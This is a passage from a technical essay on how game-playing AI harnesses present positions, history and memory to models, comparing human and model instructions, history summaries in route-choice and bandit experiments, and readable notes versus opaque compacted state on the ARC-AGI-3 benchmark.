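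A developer could also send the model a FEN and print a diagram of the board in the log. This is a sensible compromise, but the developer is then checking a diagram that the model never received. If the harness draws the diagram from the game engine and makes a mistake when it writes the FEN, the log will look correct while the model plays from the wrong position.

### Giving people and models the same instructions

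Researchers who compare models with people have a further reason to care about the text, because worse instructions alone can make a model look worse than people. Andrew Lampinen's *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024) illustrates this with sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where "are" has to agree with "keys" despite the words in between. Earlier work had found that people handle such sentences more reliably than models, but only the people had received instructions and training. When Lampinen added a short prompt before the test, large models did better than the people had. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

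People and models both need to know what the task is, but they don't necessarily need identical text. Lampinen's prompt contained much less than the human training did, and it was still enough for the models.

Binz, Akata and colleagues took the idea of shared text much further in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain text, including the instructions and more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants, and fine-tuned a Llama model, which they called Centaur, on the result. In almost all of those experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the specialised theories psychologists had built. The method lets a person read a transcript and see what information the participant had, but it only works for experiments that can be turned into text without losing anything essential.

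Critics doubt that Centaur treats the text as a participant would. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues pointed out that it can recall strings of digits far longer than any person can. Liu and Ding, in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), removed the task instructions or replaced them with misleading ones, and found that Centaur often still predicted people's choices well. This suggests that much of its accuracy came from patterns in the earlier choices. A person who received the misleading instructions would have behaved differently. Giving people and models the same text makes a comparison fairer, but they may still use different parts of it.

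In ARC-AGI-3, people see the board as a coloured picture, while models receive it as a grid of numbers. A person can easily pick out a shape or a wall in the picture. In the model's input, two vertically adjacent cells can be 64 numbers apart, so a vertical line becomes the same number repeated at long intervals.

The human results come from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for puzzle skill. Participants received $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, and attempted about nine games per session. Each level's baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Excluding people who gave up probably makes the typical person look somewhat more efficient than they are. Participants had no scratch pad or code interpreter, whereas the official harness lets a model keep notes between turns.

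People therefore have an advantage from the picture, while models have one from the notes, and it is hard to say which matters more. GPT-6 Astra, in one harness, has needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which weakens the once reasonable explanation that models did badly on these games because of the number grid.

### Having a person play from the prompt

Developers could turn Paech's question into a small experiment. The procedure below is an illustration for a chess agent and not an established protocol.

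1. Save the exact text that the harness sends to the model at 20 turns, each from a different game. Include the tool descriptions and the required reply format. The turns should come from different games because a person would remember the previous turn, and the model has only what is in its context.
2. Give the text to five people who play chess but have never worked on the harness. They get no diagram. If they use pen and paper, write that down.
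3. Ask them to set up the position on a real board, say whose turn it is, and list anything they had to guess. Compare their boards with the game engine's record.
4. Ask them to choose a move and write it in the required format, then run their reply through the harness's own parser.
5. Give the same 20 positions to five other players of similar strength on an ordinary board, and have a chess engine grade both groups' moves. If the second group plays much better, the text is getting in the way.
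6. Fix what went wrong and try again with new people, since the first group now knows what the text is supposed to mean.

This would catch a label like "nokey", a position the harness has recorded wrongly, two contradictory instructions, and a reply format that nobody can follow. It would often catch missing information too, because people tend to ask for it. But a person who read the rules of *farmers* might assume the missing rules, as the Gemini models did, and never mention it, so the developer should compare the answers with the engine and not rely on the testers' comments.

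The trial can also flag a format that works for the model. Several testers would probably set up the board incorrectly from a FEN, but o4-mini scored best with FEN. Before rewriting a format because people dislike it, the developer should check that the model has trouble with it too.

Human testers would miss other faults. People can't see that one row of the board is a token longer than the next. They would read the whole list of legal plays, whereas the models in the Guandan experiments never chose a play beyond the seventh. They would also know not to take an exaggerated instruction literally, such as the Diplomacy prompt's warning about holds. To find these faults, the developer has to run the model itself on two versions of the same text and compare its moves.

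## How much history to give, and in what form

A record of past play grows with every round, whereas a description of a chess position is about as long at move 60 as at move 1. A model that keeps nothing between calls has to reread the whole record each time it acts, and in a long repeated game the history soon takes up most of the context.

The route-choice game from Goodyear and colleagues has 18 agents and 40 rounds. Suppose, for illustration, that the rules take 900 tokens, the result of one round takes 40, and an agent's reply with its reasoning takes 250. The harness can send either a full transcript, with every reply and result, or a running table with only the results.

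| Tokens sent to one agent | Full transcript | Running table |
|---|---|---|
| History in the prompt for round 40 | 11,310 | 1,560 |
| History over all 40 rounds | 226,200 | 31,200 |
| Rules over all 40 rounds | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Total | 262,200 | 67,200 |

The totals are large because the harness sends round 1 again 39 times, round 2 again 38 times, and so on, for a total of 780 entries. Doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples the history sent. For all 18 agents, the transcript takes about 4.7 million tokens and the table about 1.2 million.

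A history can be much shorter than either if the harness keeps only how often the agent took each route and how much it earned there on average. A game with two routes then needs two lines, however many rounds the agent has played.

### One round in eight versions

Goodyear and colleagues varied whether the history listed the agent's own past routes or everyone's, whether it reported payoffs or regret, and whether it was a transcript or a summary. They tested all eight combinations.

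Regret is how much more the best available action would have earned than the action taken. Suppose 13 drivers take the route O-R-D and 5 take O-L-D. With the 400 points each driver starts with, the fixed cost of 210 and the 10 points per driver, a driver on O-R-D earns

400 − 210 − (10 × 13) = 60,

which matches the payoff in the paper's sample prompt. To find this driver's regret, the harness leaves the other 17 where they are and moves this one to O-L-D. That route would then have six drivers and pay 400 − 210 − 60 = 130, so the regret is 130 − 60 = 70. A driver who was already on O-L-D earned 140 and would have earned only 50 by moving, so that driver's regret is 0.

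The driver on O-R-D would find one of these four entries in its history:

| | Payoff | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Own actions | Took O-R-D; payoff 60 | Took O-R-D; regret 70 |
| Everyone's actions | Took O-R-D; 13 on O-R-D and 5 on O-L-D; payoff 60 | Took O-R-D; 13 on O-R-D and 5 on O-L-D; regret 70 |

In the summary, the entry is listed directly below the previous round's entry. In the transcript, it is a separate message that follows the reply in which the agent weighed the likely costs and chose O-R-D. The agent's reply for round 2 comes next, then the result of round 2, and so on.

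The name "summary" is slightly misleading, because the list still includes every round. It leaves out the agent's earlier reasoning, so comparing the transcript with the summary largely tests whether an agent plays better when it doesn't reread what it wrote. The layout also differs, and an experiment that deleted the old reasoning but kept the sequence of messages would show which of the two differences matters.

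With two routes, even the shortest entries contain nearly all the information in the longest ones. A payoff of 60 means that 13 drivers took the agent's route and 5 took the other, and a regret of 70 implies the same split. The exception is a regret of 0, which a driver gets whenever their route has nine drivers or fewer. So the entries mostly differ in how much arithmetic they leave to the agent. In the second version of the game, where a free link creates a third route, an agent can't recover everyone's choices from its own payoff.

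According to the printed instructions, every driver will also see the number of drivers on each route and their own payoff after each round. Six of the eight prompt versions omit at least one of these figures. A person trying to play from those prompts would probably ask where the missing figures were.

### How the agents played

For each version, Goodyear and colleagues averaged four measures over the 40 rounds: the number of drivers on a key route, the payoff, the regret, and how often each agent switched. They compared play with the equilibrium, where no driver can gain by switching alone. At equilibrium, drivers split evenly in the two-route game and all take the link in the three-route game.

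They also measured whether play moved towards equilibrium over time. In the two-route game, they added up how far each route's number of drivers was from nine, so a split of 13 and 5 scores 8. They then calculated the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between this score and the round number. A negative value means play got closer to equilibrium as the game went on.

| History | Two routes: spread in drivers per route | Three routes: average drivers on the link route |
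|---|---|---|
| Transcript, everyone's actions, payoff | 7.26 | 4.74 |
| Transcript, own actions, payoff | 7.24 | 8.25 |
| Transcript, everyone's actions, regret | 6.71 | 9.90 |
| Transcript, own actions, regret | 7.99 | 17.52 |
| Summary, everyone's actions, payoff | 3.52 | 10.88 |
| Summary, own actions, payoff | 2.27 | 15.90 |
| Summary, everyone's actions, regret | 2.94 | 17.36 |
| Summary, own actions, regret | 2.11 | 17.71 |
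| Human participants (Rapoport and colleagues) | not comparable | 14.82 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 18 |

The two-route column gives the spread because the average is nine drivers per route even when the crowd swings from one route to the other and back. The paper labels these spreads standard errors, but their size better fits the swings from round to round.

Summaries made play much steadier. In a typical round, about 15% of drivers took the less crowded route when given a transcript, compared with about 40% when given a summary. The first share is roughly a split of 15 and 3, where drivers earn 60 points on average, and the second is roughly a split of 11 and 7, where they earn 96. Regret was four to five times lower with summaries. The correlation with the round number was negative for every summary version and close to zero for the transcripts.

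Regret figures made the most difference in the three-route game. In that game, the link route leaves an agent at least 30 points better off than either of the others, whatever everyone else does, so its regret is always 0 if it takes the link and at least 30 if it takes another route. Once an agent has tried the link, it only has to repeat the choice that gave it zero regret. When agents saw regret figures and only their own actions, nearly all of them used the link, even with a transcript.

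Agents that saw only their own actions also switched less in both games. Goodyear and colleagues suggest that agents that saw everyone's actions tried to predict what the others would do and then drew the wrong conclusion. One agent expected drivers to leave O-L-D for O-R-D, but moved there too. Agents with transcripts also tended to react only to the most recent round. These explanations are tentative because they come from an informal reading of the replies, and for each version the paper's appendix shows only one agent's reasoning from the last round of a single game.

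The effect of summaries is large and appears on nearly every measure, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the evidence covers only one model, GPT-4o, in one family of games, and the paper doesn't report how many games were played with each version.

### Equilibrium, good play and human play

An agent close to equilibrium is choosing well for itself, given what the others do, but the group can still do badly. This happens in the three-route game because of Braess's paradox. Each driver earns 40 points at equilibrium and would earn 100 if nobody used the link. The summaries and regret figures that brought agents closest to equilibrium in that game also brought them close to the 40-point result, so someone running a fleet of these agents might well prefer the versions that end up further from equilibrium.

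The version closest to equilibrium was not the closest to human play. People put an average of 14.82 drivers on the link. Agents given a summary of their own actions and payoffs came nearest to that, at 15.90. The version closest to equilibrium exceeded the human average by almost three drivers.

Since the instructions say players will see the route counts and the payoff, the fairest comparison with people uses the versions that include everyone's actions and payoffs. In those versions, GPT-4o put 4.74 drivers on the link when given a transcript and 10.88 when given a summary. A researcher who used only the version with regret and own actions would conclude that GPT-4o finds the equilibrium more reliably than people do, even though the harness did a calculation for GPT-4o that people had to do themselves.

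The regret figure of 70 is calculated correctly, but it assumes that one driver moves and the other 17 stay put. If all 13 drivers on O-R-D switched because of it, O-L-D would have 18 drivers, each earning 10 points. Identical agents given the same figures could easily do this. In these experiments, regret figures didn't noticeably increase switching in the two-route game when the history was a summary, but the risk of drivers switching together depends on how the model reasons about the others.

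### Counts and averages instead of a record

A multi-armed bandit is a simpler repeated choice, with no other players. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) gave models five buttons. One button produced a point 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time. The model saw only the result of the button it pressed, so it sometimes had to press buttons that looked worse in case one of them was the best.

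"Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?" tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a game of repeatedly choosing among buttons with unknown chances of reward. The prompts varied in several ways, including whether the history was a raw list of rounds or a summary giving the count and average reward for each button. In games of 100 rounds, the only combination that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, the summary, and a request to reason step by step. The summary did not help by itself. With an otherwise basic prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button during the second half of the game in 5 of 10 runs with the raw list and 6 of 10 with the summary.

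Krishnamurthy and colleagues then ran the successful prompt for 200 rounds, 40 times with each form of history. The agent gave up on the best button in 3% of runs with the summary (about one run) and 12% with the raw list (about five), a difference that could be due to chance (two-sided Fisher exact test, p ≈ 0.20). The median reward, however, was higher with the raw list. On a scale where 0 is what a poor button earns and 1 is what the best one earns, the agent scored 0.65 with the raw list and 0.54 with the summary.

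The two results are consistent. With the raw list, the agent tended to commit to one button, which worked well when it had picked the best one, while with the summary it kept trying the others. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count the summary as the success because an agent that has abandoned the best button won't recover, however long the game lasts. In a game of only 200 rounds, a developer who cared about typical earnings could reasonably choose the raw list.

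Each of these buttons has a fixed chance of giving a reward, so the order of the results doesn't matter, and the counts and averages keep all the relevant information. The summary also saves the model some arithmetic and is what a person would want to see. *DORA Explorer* (2026) uses the same form, with one line per coloured button showing the number of presses and the average reward.

The same summary could mislead a driver in the route-choice game. Suppose an agent's history shows that it has earned an average of 100 points on O-R-D. The drivers may have split nine and nine every time, which earns each of them 100. Or the agent may have shared the route with 16 others half the time, earning 20, and had it to itself the other half, earning 180. The average is the same, but the second game is much less stable. Average regret would distinguish the two cases, since it is 0 in the first and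 75 in the second.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues point to another limit of summarizing history as averages. When there are many options, or their value depends on the circumstances, an agent may try each one only a few times in each situation. A table of averages is then almost as long as the raw history, and somebody has to decide which cases are similar enough to combine.

Newer models handle simple bandits better, at least with a summary. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three options and a summary showing the average reward from each. They scored regret from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. When the options had meaningless names and fixed rewards, Qwen3-32B scored 0.15 to 0.16 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 0.15, about the same as a standard bandit algorithm. They compared the summary with the full history only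 on Qwen3-32B, which did better overall with the summary.

The words in the summary still mattered. In one version the options were fields, and "Productive Grassland" gave the lowest reward while "Arid Desert" gave the highest. OLMo 3.1 32B scored 0.97, choosing the worst field almost every time. Gemini stayed at 0.15 with the fields but rose to 0.56 in a similar test with clothing. Names that make a summary easier to read can encourage a bad first guess, and an average can't correct that guess if the agent never tries anything else.

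### Longer histories and newer models

Goodyear and colleagues cite earlier findings that models struggle to pick out relevant information as a prompt approaches the longest input they can take. This is unlikely to be the main problem in their own experiment, because the transcript after 40 rounds is about 11,000 tokens long by the rough count above, and GPT-4o can take 128,000.

The content of the history may do more harm than its length. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models in four games where cooperation is best for the group but players can be tempted to cheat. Games lasted up to 500 rounds, and the agents saw between 0 and 80 previous rounds. In 18 of the 28 model-game pairings, cooperation fell as the agents saw more history. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it saw two rounds and 20.6% when it saw 80.

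Liu and colleagues then replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation of the same length, and much of the cooperation returned, so length alone can't explain the decline. They attribute it to defections provoking further defections, which a long history keeps in front of the agents for dozens of rounds. Agents that answered without written reasoning were often less affected. In the other ten pairings of model and game, cooperation stayed at 95% or more however much history the agents saw.

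This may also be part of why leaving out the order history helped in the Diplomacy replays, since a player who forgets old attacks is easier to cooperate with, though also easier to exploit.

The layout of the history had less effect in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), in which pairs of agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents saw the history as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. For GPT-5.2, cooperation differed by at most 6.2 percentage points between any two formats. Differences for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 were not statistically significant, although Gemini's was 13.8 points. By contrast, rewriting the description of the agent's character from a plain paragraph into a list of points cut GPT-5.2's cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%.

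This result weakens any general rule that a table works better than a narrative. It is weaker evidence about long games, because ten rounds produce little history, and the study didn't test whether agents should reread their old reasoning.

The advice to give agents less information about others has a clearer counterexample. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT-5.4 mini agents choose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. Travel takes 60 minutes when the agents split evenly and nearly 100 when they all take the same road. Agents that saw only their own road and travel time for the last five rounds switched roads almost every round. In one run, a split of 29 and 21 became 2 and 48 in the next round. The typical trip took 96 minutes, compared with about 61 if the agents had chosen by coin flip.

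When the harness added yesterday's travel time on both roads, the typical trip fell to 71 minutes and agents switched in 66% of rounds. As in the route-choice game, an agent that knew the formula for travel times could have worked out the other road's time from its own, so the report mainly saved it a calculation. More information about the other agents made play steadier here, but Goodyear and colleagues found the opposite.

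The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference is responsible. Ezaki and colleagues used a newer model, showed it five days of history while Goodyear and colleagues showed every round, and told all agents to consider how others might react to the same information. A developer who wants steady play will have to test how much each agent should see about the others. All-human groups that received the two-road report stayed near an even split. Ezaki and colleagues did not test all-human groups without a report, so it is unknown whether such groups would have swung back and forth too.

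### Who chooses what to leave out

Almost anyone would rather read a page of results than 40 rounds of transcript, but a reader of the summary can't see what it leaves out. Each summary above reflects somebody's judgement about what matters. Goodyear and colleagues dropped the earlier reasoning, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues dropped the order of events. Dropping the order was safe only because each button's chance of giving a reward never changed.

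The model can choose for itself which history to keep. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), a model searching for good materials chose which past results to keep, up to a limit of 64 or 128. On one dataset it did about as well as with the standard procedure, but the runs were too short to test the method reliably beyond about 300 steps. A developer can read the results the model kept, but it would be harder to find out why it discarded the others or whether it later needed one of them.

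*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) goes further and removes past results from the prompt. The agent can still learn from them through a statistical tool, but it never sees the individual results. With this setup, it explored more widely and stayed less close to candidates that had already worked. Whether this helped depended on the dataset. The prompt would be much shorter for a person to read, but they would also need the tool's output to understand a choice.

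A harness can keep the complete record even when the agent receives only a summary. The developer can then recalculate a few entries and look for missing facts that would have changed the decision. For example, one sample summary printed by Goodyear and colleagues lists a payoff of 20 for the only driver on O-R-D, but the cost formula gives 180. The mistake may exist only in the illustration, but anyone who knows the formula can find it quickly. Nobody could check an entry this way if the harness or the model provider had compressed the history into an unreadable form.

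## Notes people can read and stored state they cannot

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, an agent learns the rules by trying things out, and what it discovers on turn 10 may determine what it should do on turn 200. A full-sized board has 4,096 cells, so the harness can't keep sending every earlier board, and the agent needs a shorter record of what it has learned.

An agent can carry information between turns by writing visible notes. It adds the notes to its reply, and the harness sends them back on the next turn. A developer can open the log and read exactly what the agent kept.

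The other way depends on the provider, the company that runs the model. Many current models reason privately before they reply, and the provider can keep this reasoning between calls. When the conversation grows too long, the provider can also replace the older part with a shorter item, a process called compaction. The developer's software may store this item and send it back with the next call, but the developer can't read it.

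ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations.

### What the encrypted item contains

OpenAI's *Compaction*, a guide for developers using its GPT models, describes the procedure. The developer sets a threshold, such as 200,000 tokens. When the conversation passes it, OpenAI's server compacts the conversation and returns an encrypted item as part of its response. The developer then continues the conversation with the item added, and can delete everything before it. OpenAI describes the item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

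The item could be an ordinary text summary that OpenAI has encrypted, which anyone with the key could read. It could also hold numbers that a model can use but that don't stand for words, in which case the key would not help a human reader. Either would look to a developer like a string of meaningless characters.

The newer version of the guide offers some evidence that the compaction item contains text. OpenAI mentions settings that apply while the model "produces the summary", and explains that automatic compaction saves the descriptions of any tools the developer added mid-conversation, in order, inside the item. But the guide doesn't specify the item's format, and the item could contain more than a summary, so whether it is text remains uncertain.

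The retained reasoning is a clearer case, because OpenAI can evidently read it even though outside developers can't. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, automated classifiers check the model's reasoning for unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI also published abridged chains of thought for two of the model's mathematical results.

Developers can't check an encrypted item or correct mistakes in it. For example, if a developer requests compaction explicitly instead of letting it happen automatically, the item doesn't keep the added tools, and the developer has to supply them again. A developer who doesn't know this rule can't check the item for a missing tool, as they could with readable notes, and finds out only when the agent fails to use it.

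OpenAI's sample code asks the model to plan a trip to Kyoto, compacts the conversation, and then asks which city the trip is to. A developer could similarly question a game-playing agent after compaction about the rules it has discovered, as a partial check on what the compacted item retains. This only works for facts the developer thinks to ask about, and the answer might come from an earlier message that OpenAI kept alongside the item.

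### Turning on two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's trouble to two features of the official harness.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the plans that led to them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each cell takes at least one character, so the conversation could hold at most 42 full-sized boards. An early note would disappear with its message unless the model had copied it into a later reply.

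OpenAI reran the games through its own interface, retaining the model's reasoning and using compaction instead of truncation. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI observed that it thought for less time before each action and followed more coherent strategies.

The score for each level is the squared ratio of the human baseline number of actions to the player's. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a level never earns more than 100%, and later levels carry more weight. Only actions that change the game count, so longer reasoning does not lower a model's score.

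OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. A player who finished every level with about 44% more actions than the baseline would get that score. The baseline is a little uncertain because The Decoder described it in March as the second-best of ten first-time players, whereas ARC Prize's September comparison with Astra uses the median. The scores are therefore more reliable for comparing two harnesses than for comparing models with people.

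The experiment shows that GPT-5.6 Sol played much better with more memory. OpenAI reports that retaining the reasoning improved play and adding compaction improved it further, but the tripled score is for both changes together. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result because it recommends the same interface and settings to developers. It also trained its models with their earlier reasoning available, so they rarely needed good notes and may never have learned to write them.

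François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's argument. He ruled out software made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use, according to comments reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

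### GPT-6 Astra with each kind of memory

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested the model with both harnesses on its semi-private games, which it doesn't publish. The reasoning effort setting controls how much reasoning the model does before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Score with visible notes | Score with opaque state | Cost with visible notes (nearest $100) | Cost with opaque state (nearest $100) |
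|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The best scores, 62.7% with notes and 99.9% with opaque state, come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at max effort to about 80 at low effort. Astra scored at least 96.7% with opaque state at every setting, so extra thinking made little difference there. It helped much more with notes, perhaps because a model that no longer has its earlier conclusions must work them out again.

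The runs that relied on readable notes also cost between $9,000 and $29,000 more at every setting, even though the notes are short. ARC Prize compared token use on the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, and found that the opaque-state runs used 49% fewer tokens in total. Across all the runs, the Provider Adapter harness was about 3.66 times faster.

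The 49% figure covers only about a third of the 480 possible pairs. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* lists 55 games in the semi-private set, and the public set has 25, each with six effort settings. The games covered are presumably the easier ones, since Astra solved them even with notes alone, and the difference on harder games could be larger or smaller.

The strangest result is in the bottom row of the table, where Astra with notes scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but the way the harness works might. A model that can't reason privately has to think in its reply, which the harness sends back on the next turn. At low effort, the model may do some of that thinking in private reasoning, which the harness discards. If so, low effort reduced the score because the model could no longer see some of its useful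 thoughts on the next turn.

The same row also suggests that retained reasoning can't explain the whole gap. At the "none" setting, Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness. If that setting switches private reasoning off, there was little or none to retain, and much of the benefit would have come from how the harness kept the rest of the conversation. This evidence is indirect because it depends on what the setting does inside OpenAI's system.

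Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, which is a reason not to rely on small differences between rows. The article's title is misleading because the 62.7% came from a harness too. Astra's note-taking affects one score, and OpenAI's memory management system affects the other.

### Could a person play from Astra's notes?

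In its visible notes, Astra developed a compact shorthand for tracking objects, controls and plans. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. It published a few lines with short explanations. This one comes from a game called s5i5:

`9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)`

ARC Prize explains that the line matches operations to the coordinates of the controls that perform them. In this game, the numbers 8, 9, 10 and 14 stand for colours, and the coloured mechanisms change length. The line can therefore be read piece by piece:

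- `9−=(39,4)` probably means that selecting the cell at (39,4) shortens the colour-9 mechanism.
- `rotate=(49,18)` means that selecting the cell at (49,18) turns something, although the line doesn't identify what turns or in which direction.
- `14+=(59,11)` probably means that selecting the cell at (59,11) lengthens the colour-14 mechanism.

A person with this line and a picture of the board could operate three controls if they knew whether the column or the row comes first. They could not play well, because the line doesn't give the length each mechanism should be.

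Another note from the same game gives part of a plan: `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`. A reader could carry out these steps but would struggle to repair the plan if one failed, because the note omits the reason the colour-8 mechanism has to extend to 3 and then go back to 1. Perhaps it has to be out of the way while the other mechanism moves.

A third note, `L8: hub q2 (8↓)`, is harder to understand. ARC Prize explains that it records the level and a "local rotation index". Someone who had played the game for a while might guess that "q2" is a position of the rotating hub, but a newcomer probably wouldn't. By contrast, a note from a game called wa30, `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, needs almost no explanation. The player is at (24,20), carries nothing and faces west.

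These notes vary in legibility, and are legible mostly to people who already know the game. The definition of legibility requires no more than that, but a developer who tests the notes on colleagues who have watched the replays could be misled. ARC Prize also chose these examples and supplied the explanations, so they don't show how a typical page of Astra's notes would look to an outsider. A fair test would give people the current board and the complete notes, without explanations, and ask them to finish the level.

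If they failed, the developer could ask Astra for a key to its symbols at the start of each game. This would use some tokens, but far fewer than writing every note in full sentences. The developer could also check the key against the original notes, which is not possible with an encrypted item.

### Why the gap is not the price of legibility

Astra scores 37 points lower with the Standard harness, where people can read its notes, than with the Provider Adapter harness. The table doesn't show how much of that gap comes from readability, because the harnesses also differ in other ways. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra keeps its private reasoning, and OpenAI's system shortens long conversations. With the Standard harness, Astra loses its private reasoning and has to choose what to write down each turn. ARC Prize designed the Standard harness to give every provider's model the same minimal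 interface, and the readability of the notes is a side effect.

If OpenAI gave developers a decrypted copy of everything Astra retained, but sent the model the same input as before, the developers could read any text in the copy and Astra's score would stay the same. Encrypting the notes in the Standard harness and decrypting them just before each call would hide them from people, but it would not raise the score, because the model would still receive the same input.

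If the compaction item is encrypted text, OpenAI could give developers the same memory in readable form without reducing performance. If it instead holds numbers with no equivalent in words, somebody would have to translate it. The translation might take more tokens, or it might lose something the model used and so reduce the points it scores.

Later results show that the gap also varies a lot between models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the following scores from ARC Prize's December announcement. It gives only the Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. That model's other score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness, so placing that score in the right-hand column is an inference.

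| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Gemini loses 48 points without its provider's memory features, and Claude about 16. The models may differ in how well they take notes, or in how much their training made them depend on retained reasoning. Astra's successor, about two and a half months later, scored almost eight points higher than Astra with visible notes, so some of the original gap came from a weakness that OpenAI could reduce.

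The prompt may also affect the gap. ARC Prize at one point rewrote its standard instructions to explicitly invite models to carry context forward alongside their action. The change would help only a model that wasn't already taking notes, and it suggests that ARC Prize thought some models needed the reminder.

OpenAI also warns in the Astra announcement that each compaction can drop details about why a fix failed or how a component behaves. Codex, its coding agent, therefore has an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes when the context fills up and search the earlier conversation for anything missing from the notes. The feature shows that retained reasoning and compaction are not always enough, even for a model trained to use them. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether users can read the notes.

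### Near-perfect scores with readable files

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, using readable memory, scored about as high as Astra, which reached 99.9%. This suggests that a high score does not require opaque memory. Strands Agents is an open-source toolkit for building agents, and the team behind it published the harness code.

The Strands harness writes the current board to a text file and adds every board to a log. When the agent runs out of planned moves, the harness starts a new call to the model. The model can search the log, write and run Python scripts, and compare its predictions with what happened. It then saves its next moves to another file, and the harness carries them out. The published code creates a fresh agent for each call, so private reasoning doesn't pass directly from one call to the next. To keep any of it, the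 model has to write it in its files or its written plan.

This is strong evidence that a model can win these games with memory that people can read, but weaker evidence about how that memory compares with memory they cannot read.

The Strands team measured its own result on 25 games, the same number as in the public set. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* says that outside teams report their own scores on public games and that ARC Prize doesn't normally verify those scores. Public games can also be easier for a model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard with what OpenAI describes as the official harness.

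Developers can also tune a harness to games they have seen, even unintentionally. The Decoder reported that in an earlier test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Strands harness seems more general, since one set of tools handled all 25 games. But it builds on PRO-LONG, a harness whose developers worked on ARC-AGI-3 early on, so its design isn't entirely independent of the benchmark.

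Strands Agents compares its 99.95% with the 30.16% that Opus 5 scored on the official leaderboard, but the two results differ in games, memory and tools. A model that can run code can search thousands of possible move sequences before making a move, and the score doesn't count that search as actions. Tools alone don't guarantee success, since OpenClaw, another agent with memory and code tools, scored 5.2% on the public games in May 2026.

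ARC Prize also ran Astra with PRO-LONG and saw it write small libraries of code for individual games. For a maze game with guards, Astra built separate programs for finding a route, fighting, and predicting patrols, plus one that compared its predictions with what it observed. Code like this can be a very useful note because a developer can run it as well as read it. If the patrol program predicts the wrong square, its model of the game contains an error.

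However, reading everything would take a long time. The Strands agent wrote 734 scripts over 25 games, or about 29 per game. A developer could examine the scripts behind one bad decision, but would probably not review them all.

"The Duck", an agent from Tufa Labs, gives a better idea of what readable memory can do on unseen games. According to ARC Prize (2026), it won the first milestone prize in a competition with hidden games on Kaggle, a site for machine learning contests. It ran Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open model, on the competition's own hardware, so no outside provider withheld its reasoning.

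The Duck turns the game state into variables in a live Python session. It can view the board as an image, as a grid of characters, or through a tool that zooms in on regions, and it chooses among these as needed. When the conversation gets too long, its harness discards the oldest messages. OpenAI had identified this kind of truncation as a problem for GPT-5.6 Sol, but The Duck can keep what it learns in variables, which can remain after the messages that created them are discarded. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance and that letting it improvise worked better.

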